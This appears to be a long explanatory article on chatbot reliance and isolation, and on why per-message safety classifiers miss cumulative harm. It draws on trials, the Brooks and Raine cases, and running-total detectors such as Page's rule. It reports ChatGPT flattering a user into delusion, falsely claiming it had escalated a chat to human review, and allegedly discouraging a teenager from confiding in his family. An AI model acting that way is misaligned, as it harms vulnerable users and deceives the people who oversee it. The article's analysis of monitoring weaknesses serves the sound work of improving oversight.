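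Length is an imperfect measure of reliance in any case. Marta's conversations are short, and she has one before every email.

The larger limitation is that everyone in the sample had reported harm. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how often a chatbot claims a unique connection with people who come to no harm. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these 19 people and can't be used to diagnose delusional conversations in general.

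In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included claims of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These allegations don't establish what caused the harm. Before the suits, OpenAI had publicly described what it optimises ChatGPT for, and Moore and colleagues cite that statement as an example of providers denying that they optimise for time spent. In August 2025 the company also announced changes that included referrals to services such as crisis lines, and human review when a user seemed likely to hurt someone.

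### The 28-day trial

Researchers can use an experiment to address questions they can't answer from the logs, because they decide who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for 28 days. Participants were supposed to talk to it for at least five minutes a day.

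The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. At the end they measured loneliness, socialising with other people, problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences) and emotional dependence on the chatbot, which covered distress at being separated from it and a feeling of needing it.

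With time spent held constant, both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The coefficients for dependence were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than those who chose their own. These effects are small, and none fits the idea that a warmer or more intimate chatbot creates more dependence.

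They also aren't pure effects of the random assignment. The voice groups chose to spend longer with the chatbot, about 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Holding time constant therefore adjusts for something the assignment changed, and can mean comparing different kinds of people. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but would be a keen user in the text group.

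More worryingly, participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. Participants chose how much time to spend, so this is only a correlation, and something else, such as a bad month, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

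Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Chatbots may have comforted users while replacing other people, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could also explain both changes.

Reliance doesn't require emotional conversation, which matters for someone like Marta, who wants help with a practical problem. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, those who discussed non-personal topics were more dependent on it than those who chose their topics freely. ChatGPT also often encouraged contact with others. In the text group, an automated classifier labeled an average of 23% of its messages as reminding users of the value of human connection, and 15% as suggesting social activities.

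A small group of heavy users is also hard to see in the averages. Typical participants spent around five minutes a day with the chatbot, while the heaviest user spent almost 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an automated analysis of more than three million real conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. In both the trial and the platform data, very high use was associated with signs of dependence and less socialising. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

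### Trials of warmer chatbots and companions

The clearest experimental evidence on reliance comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this "steering vector" to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised the topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and whether the model could access the person's earlier chats.

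The researchers measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. On a 100-point scale, reliance was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. The gap between topics was larger, with people who discussed emotional matters scoring 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The researchers assigned people at random, so differences in loneliness at the start can't readily explain these results.

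One finding counts against at least the simplest form of the third step. The warmer versions made people feel better understood, by 10.3 points. But that feeling declined over the month with every version, by an average of 1.7 points a week, while sadness at ending the conversation rose by 1.9. People grew more attached to the AI while feeling less understood by it, so reliance may increase without a growing sense of special understanding.

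Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions and declined with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on their scale, where 0.5 produced the most attachment.

None of this harmed people's social lives within the month. The researchers combined loneliness and social connectedness into a single score for social health, and the warm and cold versions differed by 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is fairly informative about conversations of five to ten minutes a day, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to an assistant for hours. The trial also compared chatbots with one another, so it can't rule out an effect that they all share.

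Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. Replika users expressed a stronger desire for company than the other group after one and two weeks, but not after three. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends.

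The researchers contacted participants again four weeks after the trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and people who volunteer for a study may not be the most prone to attachment. Still, participants did not generally withdraw from other people after three weeks with a product designed for companionship.

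Chatbots designed for treatment can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI therapy chatbot had fewer symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. For someone with no therapist, relying on such a tool may be an improvement.

### Whether loneliness comes first

Much of the correlation between heavy use and isolation might arise because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. If so, they had few advisers to begin with, and the assistant did not replace any.

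The longest studies give this explanation some support. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, increased use did predict increased loneliness. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and suggest that the influence may run both ways. The evidence of harm rests on the cruder measure, which is a weakness, although the broader, more stable scale may be slow to register change.

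In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they did both at the start. This fits the second step, in which use spreads from one purpose to others. But the spread isn't inevitable, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey.

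Heavier users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they couldn't show that it had fallen. Heavier users may have seen few people all along, which would fit the data equally well. And 63% of the original participants didn't return, so the results may be biased even after statistical correction.

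Initial loneliness can't explain all of the evidence, because Kirk and colleagues increased reliance by changing the chatbot and the topic. It remains a serious rival explanation for the loss of other advisers. No randomised trial here found that a chatbot made people see less of others, and the observational studies conflict on the direction. None of these studies recorded whom people consulted before making a decision, so they could miss someone who still has dinner with her sister every Sunday but no longer asks her about work.

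In an individual case, the order of events can help show whether a lack of advisers came before the reliance on the assistant. Marta's sister and a friend were giving her advice in March, so a lack of advisers can't be why she started asking the assistant. Another user with the same record of heavy use and few named friends might say in her first conversation that she has nobody to talk to. She may not have lost anyone because of the assistant, but she also has nobody to tell her when it is wrong.

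## Why scoring messages one at a time misses the pattern

Monitoring with a per-message classifier could miss what happened to Marta for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. An investigator can tell which one applies by reviewing the scores from her conversations. If they look just like the scores from harmless conversations, the evidence lay in how the messages related to one another. If they are a little higher than usual but below the threshold, each message held some evidence, but too little to trigger a flag. If many of them crossed the threshold, the classifier worked but nobody acted on its output.

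### Evidence that lies between messages

Suppose Marta asks whether to take her complaint to the union, and the assistant recommends going soon, while everyone's memory is fresh. Two weeks later she sounds less keen, and the assistant recommends waiting until her notes are complete. A good adviser could give either recommendation. But the advice changed when her mood did, although she had reported no new facts.

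Scoring the replies separately can't reveal this, however accurate the classifier is, and neither can adding up the scores. Let g be the score for the advice to go and w the score for the advice to wait. An assistant that sticks to its opinion gives the same advice twice, for a total of 2g or 2w. One that follows her mood gives one of each, for a total of g + w. A detector that leaves consistent assistants alone needs a threshold t such that

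2g < t and 2w < t

Adding these together and halving gives g + w < t, so the detector lets the inconsistent assistant through as well.

The remedy is to have one person or model compare both replies. Giving a classifier a few earlier messages as context helps only if both replies fall inside that window. Moore and colleagues' labelling model received three earlier messages, and Meta's heart predictor received up to ten turns. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes an evaluator that reads the full dialogue so far after each user prompt and each reply. It then judges whether the conversation has become parasocial, with the user forming a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. A similar evaluator for changes of advice could compare the two union replies if Marta had received both in one conversation. If she had started a new conversation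 between them, the evaluator would need the old one too.

The same remedy is needed when a user stops mentioning someone whose advice they used to seek. Marta doesn't mention her sister when she asks about resigning in May, and only a reader who has also seen the March conversations can tell that the omission matters.

Even the ordinary content of a conversation is often spread over many messages. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured this in 670 English conversations from a commercial research collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of people in many countries talking to various models. Tannenbaum listed the distinct content words the user typed in each conversation, leaving out common words such as "the", and then found the user message that contained the most of them. In 30.1% of the commercial conversations and 48.7% of the PRISM ones, no single user message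 contained more than half of these words.

In an invented example from the paper, someone asks for help choosing a light laptop for travel, then adds a budget of $900 and a need for Linux support, then rejects a suggestion and asks which of the others is better. The last message contains neither the budget nor the purpose, and no single message contains everything the assistant needs to know.

These figures measure the content of messages, so they can't be used to estimate how much manipulation a message classifier would miss. Tannenbaum analysed only what users typed, so the figures exclude the assistant's advice. Much of the spread also comes from message length, since a short message can't hold many words. The final message of a commercial conversation contained a median of 35.6% of the user's vocabulary, and the same number of words drawn at random from the conversation would have covered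 34.4%. The figures do indicate roughly how much material a reviewer misses by reading only one message, even the fullest one. The reviewer misses more in longer conversations, since the final message held about 55% of the vocabulary in conversations with two user messages and about 18% in those with five or more.

### Evidence too weak to flag

Sometimes each message does contain evidence of manipulation, but not enough to justify a flag. For example, an assistant might end a reply by offering to look over the manager's answer before Marta responds to it. An assistant that is making her dependent is slightly more likely to offer this than one that isn't, but plenty of helpful assistants offer it too.

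Suppose a classifier for encouraging reliance scores 30% of the replies in harmful conversations above 0.2, along with 20% of the replies in harmless ones, and almost never scores a reply in either above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then catches almost nothing. If the threshold is lowered to 0.2 and harm is rare, nearly all the new flags are mistakes. When one reply in a thousand comes from a harmful conversation, only about one flag in 667 is correct.

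The same scores become much more useful when added up. Over 200 replies, a harmful conversation would produce about 60 scores above 0.2 and a harmless one about 40. If the replies were independent, fewer than one harmless conversation in a thousand would reach 60 by chance. Real replies aren't independent, because one long discussion of a difficult email can raise many scores at once, so the true separation would be smaller. The remedy is still to keep the weak scores and decide based on their total, instead of deciding on each message separately and discarding its score.

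This remedy won't help with the contradictory advice about the union, because the scores there look normal. Reading the replies together could help in both situations, but it takes more work, and a reader of 200 mildly suspicious replies might miss a small difference in frequency that a running count would catch.

### Flags that nobody acts on

Now suppose the classifier does flag twelve of the replies Marta receives in April and May. The system logs each flag separately, and each one looks too minor to act on. Nobody sees that all twelve belong to the same person. A more accurate classifier wouldn't change the outcome. The company needs to total the flags for each person and make someone responsible for responding when the total is high.

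Something like this seems to have happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. They talked for about 300 hours, and he stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and published them earlier that year. Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving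 Users Into Psychosis*, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness.

Adler applied the classifiers after the fact, and Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them on live conversations. The result shows that OpenAI had a tool that could have produced warnings while Brooks was typing, but it doesn't prove that the tool did so and the warnings were ignored. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's explanation that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

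Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. When he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it said it had escalated the matter and a human would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. His emails described the pattern across the whole conversation, which no message classifier could have done, but they still didn't reach anyone who acted on them. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

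The percentages are striking, but none of these accounts gives the rate at which the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. Without that rate, nobody can say what percentage should have triggered a review, since a chatbot might also agree often with a student who gets most of her homework right.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Hendrix (2025) reported the same figures from the original lawsuit in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

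If the figures are right, a reviewer who looked only at scores above 50% would have missed 196 of the 377 flags, and one who looked only at scores above 90% would have missed 354. But even the 23 flags above 90% came from one teenager within a few months, and the Raines say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

They also allege that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Over roughly the same period, his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300, so the share of his messages that the system flagged may have changed very little. A rule that tracked the share could have missed an escalation that was obvious from the weekly count.

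The Raines say that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, received a self-harm score of 0%. If so, adding up scores across messages would not have corrected that error. A better image classifier might have recognised the danger from the photograph alone, but a reader with access to the earlier conversations would hardly have needed one, because Adam had been discussing the same plan for weeks.

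The Raines also allege that ChatGPT drew their son Adam away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he let him see, while it had seen everything. Later, after Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother, it told him it was wise for now to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. A self-harm classifier isn't designed to detect isolation, so its 377 flags measure how much danger Adam was in rather than what ChatGPT was doing to his relationships. A classifier for claims of a unique connection, like the one Moore and colleagues used, might well have caught the remark about his brother without any context.

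OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing in November 2025, it called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. It added that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

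The referrals and the flags could both be real. The Raines describe ChatGPT suggesting that Adam reach out for help and then continuing the conversation. A classifier would pass each referral on its own, but a referral's effect depends partly on the next reply, so a count of referrals needs as much context as a count of flags. The allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, also needs context, because a message recommending a suicide hotline may mention suicide. OpenAI bases its defence on what it calls a "full reading of his chat history", and the Raines also rely on the whole history, so neither side treats individual messages as decisive.

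The Raines also argue that OpenAI judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts. They cite figures from OpenAI's later report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-prompt test about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on a test with several turns. The complaint doesn't show that the two tests were otherwise equally difficult, so the number of turns may not explain the entire drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

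The case has not been decided. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with eleven others, including one that Brooks had filed. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines objected. The order paused the lawsuits until the coordinated proceeding had a trial judge. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding and approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

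The court still has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this question as potentially decisive, because product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services. A ruling on it could end some claims without anyone deciding what OpenAI should have done about the flags.

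### What message classifiers do pick up

Message classifiers can produce useful flags even when manipulation is cumulative. In Brooks's case, they flagged most of the messages Adler tested, and in Adam Raine's, if the allegations are true, they raised hundreds of flags. Some of the individual messages were alarming. The main failure came afterwards, when nobody combined the flags or responded to them.

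The cases also don't show that companies need only count the flags they already have. Both men's conversations became extreme, and people examined the scores because they already knew something had gone badly wrong. Nobody has published how many users collected as many self-harm flags as Adam but were safe. Those users might include novelists, nurses, or people who were talking honestly about an illness and getting better. Without that number, a company can't tell how many people it would trouble needlessly by reviewing every such account.

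The labels also have to match the harm. A classifier can score excessive agreement and talk of suicide because both are visible in single messages. Marta's assistant never flatters her much and never tells her to avoid her sister, so even a company that added up every flag and acted promptly on the totals would probably find nothing unusual in her account.

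## Adding message scores into a running total

A system that keeps its message scores needs a rule for turning them into a verdict on the whole conversation. It can flag the conversation if any message crosses a threshold, or it can use the highest score, the mean, or the trend from start to finish. It can also add up how far the scores exceed the average for ordinary conversations. The table applies each rule to four invented conversations, assuming a flagging threshold of 0.45 and an average score of 0.2 in ordinary conversations.

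| Message scores | Any flag | Highest | Mean | Slope per message | Total above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, five times | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, fifty times | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.0 |

The first conversation is getting worse and the second is getting better, but both have a mean score of 0.3. Their slopes differ, but the slope is zero for any conversation that has been equally bad throughout. Of the three measures, only the total is higher for fifty mildly suspicious messages than for five.

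Giving later messages more weight helps the average reflect the order of messages. If each message counts twice as much as the one before it, the worsening conversation averages 0.42 and the improving one 0.18. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for grading dialogues, combines a similar weighted average with a slope. But weighting doesn't help the average reflect persistence. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that any weighted average of identical scores equals that score, however many there are.

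Phang and colleagues tracked trends among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For each user and each emotional cue, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing the cue. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group. It isn't possible to tell from the slopes whether the model or something in the person's life caused the changes.

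A plain average of the scores is sometimes good enough. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of mental-health conversations with chatbots, found that average scores for separate exchanges closely tracked the scores for full conversations. One would expect this if a chatbot behaves much the same way throughout. But the separate scores could not reflect how earlier messages changed the meaning of later ones.

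### Why the any-flag rule punishes length

Applying a threshold to the highest message score gives the same result as the any-flag rule, because the highest score crosses the threshold exactly when at least one message's score does. This makes sense where one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots, scores each dialogue by its worst turn by default.

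The trouble is that a long conversation gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of n messages then escapes with probability 0.99ⁿ. The rule flags about 10% of harmless conversations with ten messages, but with 200 messages it flags

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Getting that down to 1% would require a false positive rate of about one message in 20,000, and a threshold that strict would discard nearly all the weak evidence.

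Phang and colleagues ran into this problem with EmoClassifiersV1, a set of prompts that a language model uses to find emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcripts used classifiers from the same project. Five broad classifiers first screen the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and potential dependence. Twenty narrower ones then check for specific cues, twelve in the user's messages, six in the assistant's, and two in an exchange between them. A narrow classifier runs only if a related screen is positive, which saves a lot of work because many conversations have little emotional content.

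One of the narrow classifiers checks whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey". The model receives the message along with earlier ones for context, and outputs yes, no or unsure. A single yes marks the whole conversation. The researchers scored the 28-day trial this way, but for live ChatGPT traffic they used a variant that classified each whole conversation in a single query.

They warn in a footnote that the any-message rule can produce more false positives in long conversations, and they offer a correction in Appendix A.3. It assumes that a standard conversation has at least K messages. For a longer one, with N messages of which m are flagged, it gives the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flag:

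adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Conversations shorter than K keep their yes-or-no score.

If K is 10, a harmless conversation of 200 messages with two false flags scores 0.10 instead of 1. The correction removes the length bias completely if false flags are independent, because a random sample of ten messages is equally likely to contain a false flag however long the conversation is.

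But it also no longer raises the score when flags persist. A conversation with two flags in 20 messages scores 0.76, while one with 20 flags in 200 messages scores only 0.66, even though it has the same flag rate and ten times as many flags.

When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others', but the overall pattern was similar. The check was useful because heavy users also tend to have longer conversations, so length bias alone could have made heavy use look more emotional. The researchers reported the uncorrected scores in their main results because they are simpler to interpret.

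### Weighing each message as evidence

A better total weights each message by the strength of its evidence. In an invented example, an offer to check the user's next email appears in 30% of the assistant's messages in harmful conversations and 15% of those in ordinary ones. A message with the offer is twice as likely in a harmful conversation, so it doubles the odds that the conversation is harmful. A message without the offer is slightly more likely in an ordinary conversation, so it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82.

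Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each message then has a weight w:

- with the cue, w = ln 2 = +0.693
- without the cue, w = ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.194

In a harmful conversation, the average gain per message is

0.30 × 0.693 − 0.70 × 0.194 = 0.072

After 50 messages of a manipulative conversation, the total is typically 3.6, which gives odds of about 37 to 1 (e³·⁶) in favor of manipulation. In an ordinary conversation the total falls by an average of 0.061 per message, so after 50 messages the odds are about 21 to 1 against manipulation.

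Individual conversations vary widely around these figures. A typical harmful conversation contains 15 offers in 50 messages, but one with 12 gives odds of only about 2.6 to 1 that it is harmful, while one with 18 gives odds of about 525 to 1. The calculation also starts from even odds. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, finding 15 offers leaves the odds at about 1 to 27.

The statistician Abraham Wald turned this kind of sum into a decision procedure in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test sets an upper and a lower limit. If the sum crosses the upper limit, the conversation is classed as harmful, and if it crosses the lower one, as ordinary. Until then, the test adds the score of the next message. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), which uses the test to study deception in control systems, states that it minimises the average number of observations needed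 to decide between two fully specified hypotheses.

Wald's test assumes that a conversation has been either harmful or ordinary from the start, so it handles an assistant that begins well and changes later poorly. After 100 ordinary messages, the total would be around −6.1. If the conversation then turned harmful, the total would take about 85 more messages to return to zero. If the test also had a lower limit, it might already have classified the conversation as ordinary and stopped.

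In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a rule that solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

S_t is the total after message t, and S₀ = 0. The system raises an alarm when S_t reaches a chosen threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so a hundred helpful replies can't build up a negative total that offsets later harmful ones. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the rule to radio signals, likewise explains that without this floor, a negative total built up before the change would delay detection.

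### Delay against false alarms

With a threshold of ln 100, which is 4.605, reaching an alarm takes roughly

4.605 ÷ 0.072 ≈ 64 harmful messages

The true average is a little lower because the floor cancels early runs of low scores, but the delay is still long. Marta's conversations are much shorter than 64 messages, so a total that restarted with each one would rarely reach the threshold.

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies Page's rule to the reasoning steps of language models, states that a threshold of ln γ allows an average of at least γ ordinary observations before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 100 therefore guarantees an average of only 100 ordinary messages before a false alarm, and each tenfold increase in that guaranteed average adds about 32 messages of delay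 in this example.

The guarantee is pessimistic. By a rough calculation, Page's rule in this example would average more than 2,000 ordinary messages before a false alarm, so it would flag fewer than one in ten harmless conversations of 200 messages. The any-flag rule would flag almost all of them, since the cue appears in 15% of ordinary messages. Page's rule reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it, because any harmless conversation will eventually trigger an alarm if it runs long enough.

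A fair comparison of two detectors has to hold the rate of false alarms constant. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this for detectors that check a model's output for invented content one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It sets every threshold to give the same average interval between false alarms, then compares detection delays. Accumulating the scores shortened the delay by about 3.4 tokens, a modest gain.

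Checking for a change after every message can also raise many false alarms if the threshold was designed for a single check. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested detectors on streams of evaluation scores in which nothing had changed. A standard rolling test that didn't account for repeated checks raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A calibrated method related to Page's rule kept false alarms at the target but missed a subtle real change.

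Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tried Page's rule and several others on 100-turn assistant conversations, to detect falling accuracy rather than manipulation. Models had to track quantities such as a budget or warehouse stock, and their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within roughly twenty turns. The decline started at the first turn, so the conversations had no normal period to use as a baseline. An assistant that flatters someone from its first reply would pose the same problem, which is a good reason to take the baseline from other conversations.

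Şenol also simulated how large a drop in accuracy must be for a detector to find it with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. In a single 100-turn conversation, the detector reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. The models in the study are old or small, but this limit comes mostly from the statistics of short sequences, so a better model wouldn't remove it.

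### Messages that repeat each other

Real messages are correlated, as Mehta and colleagues found in the delusional chat logs, but the running total so far counts each message as independent evidence.

Suppose the subject under discussion determines the scores of five replies in a row. Fifty messages then contain only ten independent observations. The total still typically gives odds of 37 to 1, but the evidence supports only about 2 to 1. Correlation also causes false alarms. Seven flags in a row are enough to take the total from zero past ln 100. If flags were independent, any given run of seven ordinary messages would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of all being flagged, but in a real conversation one long discussion could easily produce seven flags in a row.

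In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much flags cluster in real conversations. They built detectors that flag eight behaviours by assistants, including claiming emotions, encouraging attachment and presenting the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. Their best system uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to confirm them. They intend the flags to be added up over time and warn that a single flag is not evidence of harm.

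They ran this system on 6,237 replies from the group of people Moore and colleagues had studied. After a flagged reply, the next was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to receive the same flag, depending on the behaviour. One message leading to another may not explain all of this increase. If a few conversations are full of claimed emotions and most contain none, flags will cluster even when the messages within each conversation are independent. A running total is supposed to pick up that kind of clustering, but the comparison with an average reply doesn't distinguish it from one message leading to another.

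A detector can allow for correlation by weighting each flag differently depending on whether the previous message was also flagged. If a flag follows another flag 60% of the time in harmful conversations and 50% of the time in ordinary ones, the second flag adds ln 1.2, or 0.18, instead of 0.69. A developer can also keep the original weights, run the rule on many complete ordinary conversations, and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. This is cruder but probably safer, since it doesn't depend on modeling the correlation correctly.

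Akpinar and colleagues' flag rates give some idea of how informative real scores might be. Their system flagged 14.9% of replies in the logs from people who had reported harm, and 1.5% in a random sample from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If we take these rates at face value, the total would reach ln 100 in about 21 messages instead of 64.

That is too optimistic. Besides the correlation, the two collections differ in models, users and subjects, so much of the gap may be unrelated to harm. Akpinar and colleagues say researchers still need to establish which patterns of flags predict harm to users. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) and *SafeDream* (2026) also keep running scores on assistant conversations, but mainly to guard against users who attack the model.

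### Measured delays in grooming and depression detection

Researchers who detect online grooming have faced a similar problem for longer. A groomer builds trust over many innocent-looking messages and tries to isolate the child from other people. In *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022), the F1 score for detecting "rapport building" rose from 61% when messages were analyzed one at a time to 81% when they were analyzed five at a time. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found.

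Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, built a detector that accumulates evidence as a chat continues. A classifier reads a sliding window of the latest 50 messages and labels each window suspicious or not. The system raises an alarm when enough of the last ten windows are suspicious, normally five. Raising this threshold, which they called "skepticism", made alarms more precise but slower, and the system missed more cases.

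The median delay was between 18 and 54 messages, depending on the language model, in chats that averaged about 2,000. These delays are short, but the test was unlikely to reveal the length bias because Vogt and colleagues had no complete harmless chats to test on, only segments averaging 36 messages.

In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested the same method on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless segments. The version that had the shortest delay in the earlier study caught every grooming chat, but only 21.5% of its alarms were correct. This implies about 250 false alarms, or 2% of the harmless segments. If that rate held throughout harmless chats as long as the average grooming chat, the method would flag about 70% of them.

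Its short delays were also partly misleading, because roughly three quarters of its alarms in grooming chats came at messages that annotators had not labelled as risky. An and colleagues trained another model on labels for individual messages and rewarded it for well-timed alarms. This model waited longer, caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats, and was right in 55% of its alarms.

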